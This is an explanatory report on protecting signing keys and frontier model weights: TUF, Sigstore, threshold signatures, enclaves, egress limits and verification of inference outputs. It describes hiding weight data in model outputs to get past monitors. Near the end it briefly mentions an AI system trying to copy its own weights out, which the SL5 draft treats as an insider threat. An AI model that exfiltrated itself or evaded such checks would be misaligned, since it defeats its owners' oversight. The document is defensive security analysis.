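Most software publishers can't hold a ceremony for every release. Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) for them. It grew out of Thandy, an update system for the Tor anonymity software, whose author, Mathewson (2009), hoped it would handle key compromise "relatively gracefully". TUF divides the authority of a signing key among four roles, each with its own keys:

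- **Root** lists the public keys of all four roles. Its keys can stay offline because they sign so rarely.
- **Targets** lists the files that users may install, with a hash of each one.
- **Release**, which current versions of TUF call snapshot, lists the latest version of every other list except the timestamp, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- **Timestamp** names the latest release list. Its key signs a new statement often, perhaps every day, and usually does so automatically.

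A user's computer starts with the timestamp and follows the chain to the file it needs. At each step, it checks that the list is signed with enough of the role's keys, has not expired and is no older than the last version it received. The table shows what an attacker can do with enough keys from each role, if they can also answer the computer's update requests.

| Roles whose keys the attacker has | Install malicious updates? | Hide new updates? | Combine lists from different dates? |
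|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until another role's list expires | No |
| Release | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and release | No | Yes, until the targets or root list expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Yes, until another role's list expires | No |
| Release and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root list expires | Yes |
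| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an intruder spends an hour on a company's public server and copies the timestamp key. The intruder can then keep telling some customers that last week's version is the newest, which leaves known flaws unrepaired. If the release list expires seven days after the company signed it, those customers' computers will detect a problem within a week. The company can then make the stolen key useless by naming a new timestamp key in a new root list.

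Stealing the targets keys can do more damage than the table suggests, because many projects automate the release and timestamp signatures. If an intruder steals the targets keys and uploads a malicious list, the company's own server may sign the other two lists. The intruder then has the combination that installs malicious updates, without having copied the other keys. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that in such projects, the targets role may have essentially full responsibility for what users install.

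They therefore recommend requiring more than one signature for the root and targets roles. If each key had a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts were independent, a role requiring both of two keys would have a 0.25% chance of being taken over. A role requiring any two of three keys would have a 0.7% chance, but its owner could lose one key and still sign. Independence matters more than the number of keys, because a small company that stores all its keys on one laptop gets no more protection than it would from a single key.

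Expiry dates also have to suit the role. If the servers that distribute updates synchronise once a day, the timestamp can't expire sooner than a day or two after signing, or customers would see false alarms. A root list may last several years, because renewing it means taking the root keys out of storage, and every use gives an intruder a chance to steal them. An attacker who can set back the clock on a customer's computer can make any expired list look current.

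TUF can also confine the damage to one publisher. In a trial with PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, Samuel and colleagues gave each of its more than 8,000 packages a separate targets role, so a developer's stolen key could sign only that developer's packages. The drawback was that users often had to download a release list of about 1.5 MB (460 KB compressed), because any new version of a package changed it.

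If an attacker steals enough of TUF's root keys, the owner can't reliably replace them without another channel that customers trust. TUF also depends on the software being sound when the owner signs it, so it would not have stopped the intruders who altered SolarWinds' program during the build.

### Keys that exist for minutes

Sigstore removes the long-lived signing key from the developer's hands altogether. It is a free signing service and a project of the Linux Foundation. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) describes its two main parts as Fulcio, a certification authority, and Rekor, a public log. According to Sigstore, signing a file works like this:

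1. The developer's software generates a new key pair.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, and the login provider issues a token containing their email address. An automated build job gets a token that identifies the job.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file and discards the private key.
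5. Rekor records the file's digest, the signature and the certificate. Entries stay in the log permanently.

Ali and Goundan point out in *It's ten o'clock, do you know where your private keys are?* that a file signed this way needs a timestamp to stay acceptable after its short-lived certificate expires. The log or a separate service can supply the timestamp.

Sigstore makes a copied private key almost useless to an intruder, who has only a few minutes to use it. But the brief ability to sign files is about as dangerous as before, because one signature can cover a malicious file that people install for years. An intruder who controls the developer's login can get a certificate from Fulcio for a key of their own. Malicious code in a build job, like the code that ran in OpenAI's signing process for Mac applications, could also request a certificate in the job's name if the job has permission.

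The victim gains a public record. A company that releases three programs a week can watch the log for its own name and investigate a fourth entry within minutes. This works only if somebody watches, and it fails if the intruder alters a program just before the job signs it, because the log then contains the entry the company expected. Once the company finds a bad signature, revoking the certificate has no effect because it has already expired, so users' computers have to reject the file by its digest.

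Sigstore also moves trust to the login provider. Someone who could forge that provider's tokens, as Storm-0558 forged Microsoft's, could get certificates in the name of any developer who logs in there. Someone who controlled Fulcio's key could issue certificates in anyone's name. Fulcio's certificates also go into a public log, where a developer could discover a false one. Sigstore's *Software safety, integrated* states that the service uses TUF to protect its own foundation of trust. Developers no longer have to guard a key for years, but they rely on a few organisations to keep long-lived keys safe.

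### Replacing the secret and keeping the public key

With TUF and Sigstore, the owner limits the damage from a stolen key by distributing new public keys. Cryptographers have also designed signature schemes in which the public key stays the same while the secret key changes. The simplest are forward-secure signatures, which Bellare and Miner introduced in 1999.

The owner divides the key's life into periods, such as days. At the end of each period, the owner's software computes the next secret from the current one, then erases the current one. This calculation is infeasible to reverse. Every signature includes the number of its period, and anyone can check signatures from all periods with the same public key. The scheme is forward-secure if an attacker who obtains the secret in one period still can't forge a signature for any earlier period.

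In Bellare and Miner's scheme, the secret is a list of numbers, and the calculation squares each one and keeps the remainder after division by a large number N:

Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁² mod N.

With N = 77 and a first secret of 5, the next secret is 25. Squaring 25 gives 625, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, and squaring 9 leaves a remainder of 4. Someone who steals the 9 can calculate the 4 and everything after it. Recovering 25 requires finding a square root of 9 in this arithmetic. Anyone can do that for 77 by trying every possibility, but for an N of several hundred digits it is as hard as finding the prime factors of N. The owner has to erase those factors too, right after generating the key.

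If a thief copies the secret on day 100, the signatures from days 0 to 99 remain trustworthy because the thief can't backdate a signature to those days. The owner can therefore revoke the key from day 100 onwards without disabling older software, even if no authority ever timestamped it. But even one minute of access lets the thief sign for every later day of the key's life. As with a backdated revocation, the owner must also know roughly when the theft happened.

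Everything depends on the erasure. A nightly backup that contains the secret from day 1 lets a thief calculate all of them.

Ordinary keys can provide nearly the same protection. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly‐Trusted Code Signing Certificates* (2026) let a timestamp authority's certificate last more than eleven years, but the authority may use the private key for only 15 months. If the certificate lasts longer than 15 months, the authority must remove the key from its HSM within 18 months of issuing the certificate. At least two trusted staff members must witness the deletion. After that, an intruder can't steal the key from the HSM, but old timestamps can still be verified. The rules let authorities keep some existing backups, so a copy may survive elsewhere.

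### Keeping a helper secret elsewhere

Forward-secure signatures don't protect the periods after a theft, because the signing machine holds everything needed to calculate the next secret. In the key-insulated signatures that Dodis, Katz and colleagues describe in *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes* (2003), a separate device holds a helper secret and is kept out of an intruder's reach, for example in a locked drawer. At the start of each period, the device sends the signing machine an update, which the machine combines with its current secret to get the next one.

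A key-insulated scheme tolerates theft of the secret in up to t periods. An attacker who stays within that limit can't forge signatures for any other period, earlier or later. Suppose a company changes its secret daily for a year and malware reads it on three separate days. If t is at least 3, the attacker can sign for those three days but not for the other 362. With a forward-secure key, the first theft would have exposed every day that followed.

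In the stronger version of the scheme, a thief who steals only the helper device can't sign anything. A thief who gets the secrets from both the helper and the signing machine has the key permanently. An intruder who stays on the signing machine receives each day's secret as it arrives, so key insulation helps much more against brief access than against a long intrusion.

Even one stolen day is enough, though, to sign an update that adds the thief's own public key to customers' devices.

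Dodis and colleagues also showed how to build such a scheme from any ordinary signature method, which helps explain why few people need a specially designed one. The helper's key signs a fresh public key for each period, and the signing machine attaches that signed key to its signatures. This is close to what a certification authority does when it issues a new certificate every day.

### Dividing the key among several holders

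With a threshold signature, no single machine ever holds the whole secret. Any t of the n holders can sign together, but no fewer. TUF gets a similar result by collecting separate signatures from separate keys, but then every user's computer needs all the public keys and the number of signatures to require. FROST, a threshold scheme that the internet research body IRTF published as RFC 9591 in 2024, produces one ordinary signature that a computer can check with one public key.

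FROST produces a signature in two rounds. In the first, each participating holder of a key share picks random numbers for this signature and sends the others a commitment, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. In the second, once the holders have the message and all the commitments, each uses its key share to calculate a share of the signature. Adding the signature shares gives the finished signature without anyone assembling the key.

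The shares themselves are points on a curve. For a 3-of-5 key, the person or protocol that creates the key chooses a curve of the form

f(x) = s + ax + bx²,

where s is the secret key and a and b are random. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. Three points determine such a curve, so three holders could work out s. With two points, every value of s remains possible.

An intruder who breaks in repeatedly can collect shares one by one. Herzberg and colleagues (1995) prevent this by refreshing the shares at regular intervals. Each holder picks a random curve that equals zero at x = 0 and sends every holder its point on that curve. The holders add the points they receive to their shares and erase the old shares. All five shares change, but s and the public key stay the same because every added curve is zero at x = 0.

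In a small example, the secret is 7 and the curve in January is f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x². All the arithmetic is modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. A real key uses a number about 77 digits long in place of 31. The holders refresh their shares on 1 February and 1 March, and the two refreshes together add x + 5x² to the curve.

| Holder | Share in January | Share in March after two refreshes |
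|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 23 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 4 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 |

In January, an intruder copies the shares of holders 1 and 2. In March, they copy the share of holder 4. For these three holders, the formula that recovers the secret is

s = 13 × (share 1) + 29 × (share 2) + 21 × (share 4) mod 31.

If the holders never refresh, holder 4's share in March is still 1. The intruder calculates 13 × 12 + 29 × 23 + 21 × 1 = 844, which leaves a remainder of 7. The intruder now has the whole key and can sign anything without returning, despite never having had access to more than two holders at once.

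With monthly refresh, holder 4's share in March is 23. The same formula then gives 1,306, which leaves a remainder of 4, the wrong secret. No other formula would do better, because the two old points and the new one lie on different curves and together fit every possible secret equally well. The January shares stopped being useful to the intruder on 1 February.

Refreshing the shares limits what an intruder can gain from repeated short visits, but it can't undo a complete theft. An intruder who copies three shares within the same month has the key, which later refreshes don't change. If three holders keep backups of their January shares, an intruder who copies those backups also has the key. An intruder who is still on a holder's machine during a refresh learns the new share. A holder who is offline during a refresh is left with a share that no longer works, and the others have to help rebuild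 it.

FROST protects the key from theft, but an intruder can still deceive three holders into signing something harmful, so each holder's machine has to check what it is signing.

### Which designs people use

| Design | If an intruder copies a secret | If an intruder uses the system briefly | If an intruder tries to change which keys others trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | It blocks copying, unless a backup or a flaw exposes the key | No limit on what they can sign | No protection |
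| HSM with a quorum | Same as an HSM | They must control or deceive enough approvers | Protected only if changes also need the quorum |
| Offline root key | They must reach the safe or a ceremony | They can use only the working keys, for a limited time | They need a signature from the root key |
| TUF | One role's keys are seldom enough for malicious updates | Automated signing may complete the set of signatures for them | They need enough root keys |
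| Sigstore | The key is useless after minutes | A stolen login gives valid signatures, which appear in a public log | Users' own settings decide which identities they accept |
| Forward-secure signatures | Earlier periods stay safe | No limit in the current period | No protection |
| Key-insulated signatures | Other periods stay safe, up to the limit t | No limit in the current period | No protection |
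| Threshold signatures with refresh | They need t shares from the same period | They must control or deceive t holders | No protection |

HSMs are in wide use in 2026, partly because the rules for public certificates require protected hardware. Certification authorities also commonly keep their root keys offline and use them in ceremonies. IANA (2026), which handles its root key the same way, announced the key's sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception, for the period ending in November 2025. An audit checks whether staff followed the procedures, but it can't prove that nobody has ever copied the key.

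Sigstore spread quickly among open-source developers. According to Google's *Sigstore project announces general availability and v1.0 releases* (2022), the public service became generally available in October 2022, and by that December its log had more than seven million entries, up from two million ten months earlier. The package libraries npm and PyPI now accept Sigstore signatures. TUF plays a smaller but important role in supporting such services and in Uptane, a variant for cars, where a malicious update could endanger lives.

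Threshold signatures are common among companies that hold cryptocurrency for their customers, because a single signature can move a large sum irreversibly. They are much less common for software and websites. Samuel and colleagues considered them for TUF but chose a plain list of signatures, noting that many threshold schemes had impractical requirements for setting up the keys. The list gets longer with every signer, but a few hundred extra bytes make little difference to an update system. RFC 9591 standardises only the signing and leaves out key generation, so a company that wants to refresh its key shares has to find or build a way to do so.

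Some blockchains, such as Cardano, use forward-secure signatures because a thief with an old key could otherwise try to rewrite history. Both these and key-insulated signatures are rare elsewhere. Browsers, operating systems and most HSMs don't support them, and an owner can get most of the benefit from short-lived certificates and timestamps, which are already widely supported. Samuel and colleagues also chose a simpler method, replacing keys through signed lists to avoid the complication of a secret key that changes while the public key stays the same.

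## Access controls that limit the damage to model weights

Frontier models have no equivalent of a hardware security module, because the chips that run a model need the actual weights. Owners therefore combine several weaker controls that each limit what an intruder can do with an hour of access.

Two recent frameworks describe what such a combination should contain. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue, against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to protect against organised criminals and insiders, and so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

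In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for a much stronger attacker, comparable to a thousand experts with years and up to $1 billion to spend. They wrote this first draft, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. NIST is developing its own controls for AI systems.

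These documents recommend controls but don't show which ones companies have. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the company's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these include more than 100 security controls. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed its initial design and suggested improvements, but both documents are the company's own accounts.

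### Few copies on few machines

An intruder often starts on a machine that has no access to the weights, such as an employee's laptop. If 500 of a company's 10,000 machines can read the weights, malware that lands on a random machine has a 5% chance of reaching them directly, compared with 50% if 5,000 machines can. With fewer such machines, an intruder who has an hour is more likely to spend it looking for one.

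Anthropic says it restricts where staff can store sensitive data and sets up decoy systems to help detect intruders. Decoys are useful against brief intrusions because an intruder searching in a hurry may access one before finding the real weights.

The SL5 draft confines the weights to "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each in a single building. Only work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, answering prompts and studying the model's internal workings. The company's other AI work happens on a surrounding network with no internet connection. An outsider with a stolen password therefore can't log in over the internet, and has to get into the building, recruit an insider or tamper with something the company brings in.

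Keeping model weights on a network with no outside connections suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. A company that also serves the model to customers would need different protection for those copies, because a public chatbot can't run on such a network.

### Access that expires and needs a second person

Giving an employee permanent permission to read the weights is dangerous because anyone who steals the employee's account gets it too. Under Anthropic's system, an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

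Suppose an engineer needs the weights for four hours a week. If the engineer's permission is permanent, an intruder who takes over the account can read the weights at any time. If permission is granted only for those four hours, an intruder who arrives at a random moment has a 2.4% chance (4 of 168 hours) of finding it active. Otherwise, the intruder must request access and persuade someone to approve it.

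An expiry time on access doesn't necessarily prevent copying. Someone can copy out a 3.6 TB model over a fast connection in 48 minutes, so one hour of access is enough unless something else limits the transfer. The approver also sees only the stated reason and may not know what the employee does afterwards.

Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 protections to stop "sophisticated insiders," whom it defines as people who have permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This group includes everyone who can use the approval system. The second approval still makes a stolen account less useful and gives a dishonest employee one more person to deceive.

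Under the SL5 draft, organisations choose which actions need two people's approval, with emphasis on operations involving the weights or the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two must be a weight custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. An organisation can enforce the rule by giving each person only part of a secret, so that neither can act alone.

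The draft also applies the two-person rule to the rooms that hold the machines, so an administrator shouldn't have five minutes alone with a server and a portable drive. A custodian must escort anyone without the highest clearance at all times, including suppliers' technicians. The draft also forbids wireless devices and requires interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

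Requiring two people for access can cause problems in an emergency. If a service fails at three in the morning, the company has to wake both of them or allow an exception, and an intruder may look for that exception. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among the work it still had to do in 2025.

### Running the model without reading its files

Most employees and customers need only the model's answers, so an interface can accept their prompts, run the model on a protected machine and return the output. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an older statement in which OpenAI gives this reason for offering outsiders its most capable models through an interface. An intruder who takes over a customer's account for an hour gets at most an hour's worth of answers.

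Researchers often need to do more than read a model's answers. They may want to record what happens inside the model, alter part of it or try a new way of training it. They usually do this by logging in to a machine that holds the weights and typing commands, so anyone who steals the login can do the same.

Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside the enclaves. A researcher writes a program elsewhere, and the company tests and signs it before the enclave will run it. An intruder with a stolen login therefore cannot type commands in the enclave that holds the weights. They would have to submit a malicious program and get it through testing, which takes time and leaves a record of what they tried.

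The rule makes the signing key used to approve programs critical too, because anyone who can use it can run their own code next to the weights. The company should therefore require a quorum to authorize its use, and the approvers should examine the program as well as the request.

### Releasing the decryption key only to an approved machine

Confidential computing is intended to keep the weights in a server's memory out of an administrator's reach. In its strongest form, it works as follows:

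1. The owner stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. When an AI chip starts, it measures its own software and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The signed report is called an attestation.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.
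5. The chip shuts the rest of the server out of part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

Someone with administrator rights on the server can switch it off, or perhaps send it prompts, but can't read the weights. If they replace the approved software with a version that copies the weights out, its measurements don't match those of the approved software and the key server doesn't send the key. The protection fails if the approved software has a flaw that an intruder can exploit.

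Today's hardware provides only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a weakness in the processor can expose the AI chip too. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to enforce this isolation themselves, encrypt the data they send each other and resist physical tampering. It also requires protection against an attacker who combines approved operations to extract data. Manufacturers have to design these features into the chip, which takes years.

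### Physical attacks on confidential computing

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat confidential computing on its main processor. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Access it needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | One short opportunity to install a board costing about $50, on a server with DDR4 memory | Memory protection in Intel's SGX, and attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP |
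| WireTap | Equipment to record traffic to DDR4 memory, and control of the server's software | The secrecy of an SGX machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Similar access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel's and AMD's newer protections, and the attestation that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on |

Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to withstand physical attacks like these. Their position is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers on the network, since all of the attacks require physical access to the server. But a company that adopts confidential computing to avoid having to trust its own technicians gets less protection than it may expect.

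Stealing the attestation key is the most serious result because it is a signing key that the thief can keep using after leaving the building. The thief can sign a false report that an unprotected machine is protected, and a key server that accepts the report will send the decryption key to a machine the thief controls. After an afternoon alone with one server, a thief could therefore steal weights that were never on it, and could keep doing so until the owner or manufacturer stops trusting the key.

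Physical security has to make up for this weakness. An attacker must open the server to install the board, so the SL5 draft's rule that no one may be alone with the machines makes all three attacks much harder. The draft also requires tamper protection for the parts of AI chips that handle unencrypted data, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

### How an egress limit works

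If an intruder gets past all these controls and can read the weights, an egress limit can still stop them from sending out a complete copy quickly. Investigators can use traffic totals after a theft to work out the most the intruder could have taken, and an egress limit sets that maximum in advance. The limit holds whether or not anyone notices the theft, and Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that it holds whatever method the intruder uses.

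The limit on outgoing data should apply at the edge of the group of machines that hold the weights. A limit on the company's main internet connection would have to be high enough for everyone's email and video calls, and it wouldn't stop an intruder from copying the weights to other machines inside the company. The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that administrator rights on a server aren't enough to raise it. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives that are physically protected in transit.

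Suppose the owner of a 3.6 TB model limits outbound data to 8 megabits per second, or 1 megabyte per second. At most 3.6 GB, or 0.1% of the model, can leave in an hour, and a complete copy would take almost 42 days. If the thief could first shrink the model to 259 GB, the size implied by the best-supported of Brown and colleagues' compression results, copying it would take three days. The owner should therefore base the limit on the smallest size a thief might achieve.

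The same limit must also allow the model's legitimate output. Text needs very little bandwidth, since one conversation at 100 tokens per second and about four bytes per token uses about 3,200 bits per second. The table compares text with other kinds of output, using sizes derived from Brown and colleagues' assumptions about images, voice and video.

| Output | How much fits through 8 megabits per second |
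|---|---|
| Plain text | 2,500 conversations at once |
| Images of 1.5 MB each | 40 images a minute |
| Voice | About 60 listeners at once |
| Video | One viewer |

If a company sends images or video from the machines that hold its best model, it would have to set the limit on outgoing data too high to offer much protection. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and they require other controls where it isn't. If a separate model creates the images or video, the company could run that model on machines the limit doesn't cover and send it only a text description.

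The owner can also reduce the amount of text that leaves. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the SL5 draft suggests deleting it before the answer crosses the boundary. The machines can also combine results and send out a summary. The draft lists the exact figures for the limit among its open questions.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" egress controls. These partly depend on detecting unusual bandwidth use, so that its security systems can block the suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits on outbound traffic until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed, but it didn't disclose the limits. It also said the work had required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which would help investigators after an incident.

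### Compressing text so that the limit can be lower

If the model's answers take up less space, the owner can lower the limit without serving fewer users. Rinberg and colleagues compress text with a small language model that both the sender and the receiver have. The model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct or confirm the prediction. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about

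−log₂ p bits.

A token with a probability of one half therefore takes one bit, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

In tests on real conversations between people and chatbots, an ordinary small model compressed the text to 18% of the size it has as a list of token numbers. Giving the model a small add-on trained on the conversation's topic reduced that to 9%, and choosing the add-on automatically from the user's prompt gave 10%. At 9%, a token takes about 1.35 bits, and around 59,000 conversations could fit within the 8-megabit limit instead of 2,500. An owner who didn't need that many could set a much lower limit.

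This method recovers the original text exactly, but only if the sender's and receiver's models make identical calculations. Tiny numerical differences between machines can make the text unreadable, and Rinberg and colleagues say companies' systems don't always repeat a calculation exactly.

Asking the model to shorten its answer before compression saves more space. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced answers to about 4% of their original size, roughly half the size compression alone achieved. The short answers were about as accurate, but the researchers didn't test whether they explained things as clearly.

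Their most extreme proposal lets the strongest model send only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model that isn't subject to this limit drafts a solution, asks the stronger model ten questions about it, and revises the draft using the one-bit answers. On the easier tests, the weaker model then solved between 23% and 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first. On the harder tests, it solved between 7% and 38% of them.

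Those figures overstate what the stronger model contributed. On school mathematics problems, the weaker model corrected 23.3% of its mistakes when the stronger model answered its questions and 19.1% when it answered them itself. The stronger model was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. Compressing ordinary answers is closer to practical use by a company than limiting its best model to ten bits.

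### Checking that an answer came from the model

Even under a low limit, outgoing text might contain hidden pieces of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking answers on a separate, trusted machine.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses a random number to select one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the prompt, the weights and the seed can repeat the selection and see which token the server should have produced.

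Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "fish" 0.2. In one common method, the software assigns "cat" the numbers from 0 to 0.5, "dog" those from 0.5 to 0.8 and "fish" those from 0.8 to 1. If the random number is 0.62, the output must be "dog". A server that returns "fish" has either made an error or altered the output.

The check can't require an exact match every time, because small differences in arithmetic can move the boundary between two tokens. If the random number is very close to 0.5, an honest server could produce either "cat" or "dog". The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is to have come from an honest server and flags those that are too unlikely. As a result, an intruder can hide very little information in the tokens.

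Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they estimate that an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from servers that send out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. An hour of access would yield at most about 0.02% of the model instead of 4%.

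The check takes fairly little compute because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together, typically at three to ten times the throughput of generating them one by one. A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would require less trust, but it takes hundreds or thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Meta's Llama 2. The verifier also detects ordinary faults, which gives the company another reason to run it.

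The result depends on the verifier remaining uncompromised even when the inference server is compromised. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, so the owner has one more machine to protect. The method also doesn't help if the model's intended behaviour includes revealing its weights, or if the data leaves by a route other than the model's answers.

The number of false alarms also matters. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its introduction. If these rates apply to whole answers, a company checking a million answers a day would have to investigate up to 10,000 false alarms at the higher rate or 100 at the lower one. Nobody could examine 10,000 a day by hand, so at that rate the company would need further automatic checks or a less sensitive setting.

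### What the controls cost researchers and evaluators

The ban on interactive coding would probably slow research the most. A researcher studying a model's internal workings might try 20 small changes in a day, looking at each result before choosing the next. If testing and signing each program took two hours, the researcher could try only four in an eight-hour day. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the delay by letting researchers experiment more freely on the surrounding network, but that doesn't help anyone whose work needs the protected model's weights.

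Training one model across several sites may also become impractical. Machines that train together exchange large amounts of data, and under the SL5 draft most of it would have to travel between buildings on encrypted drives. The draft suggests exchanging updates once a day, but calls the idea speculative.

Outside evaluators face similar restrictions. Those who only need to send prompts could still do so if the company offers an outside interface, but the scheme by Hurel and colleagues also includes evaluators who need the weights. Under SL5 rules, these evaluators would have to enter the building with an escort and submit their software for testing and signing. The company would then see the evaluators' tests before they ran, which could make it harder to assess the model independently.

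The controls also require staff and money. Anthropic said 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles in May 2025. Under the SL5 draft, employees in the most sensitive positions would undergo interviews and repeated background checks, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the strongest states, and suggest that governments may have to help.

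A company may accept much slower research to keep a model's weights in an enclave if the unreleased model could help build weapons, but it gains little from an enclave if it is about to publish the weights. RAND's SL3 controls are the more realistic starting point for most developers because a company can introduce them in months, without waiting for new buildings or chips.

### What the controls don't cover

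None of these controls stops the model from giving an answer that is dangerous in itself, such as a working exploit. Such an answer would pass an egress limit and an output check because it is a genuine model output. Preventing such answers requires controls on what the model will do and for whom.

The model itself may also act against its owner. The SL5 draft treats an AI system that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider. Many of the same barriers would hinder it, but Thiergart and colleagues leave measures designed for this threat to later versions.

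A company's research ideas need a different kind of protection, because a rival who learned its best techniques could train a strong model without stealing any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

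A technique may be short enough to describe in a paragraph. Five hundred characters pass through the 8-megabit limit in half a millisecond, and an employee can bypass the limit entirely by explaining the idea to a friend or mentioning it in a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways ideas can leak. The experts they consulted rated exploiting human weaknesses, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible for every category of attacker.

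The researchers mainly recommend dividing information so that few people know a complete technique. This makes it harder for colleagues to discuss unfinished ideas, which is how research usually progresses. The strictest levels could also restrict travel and communication, and the researchers expect security to conflict with productivity more than it does for weights. Even if a company ends someone's access to a server after an hour, that person still remembers what they learned.
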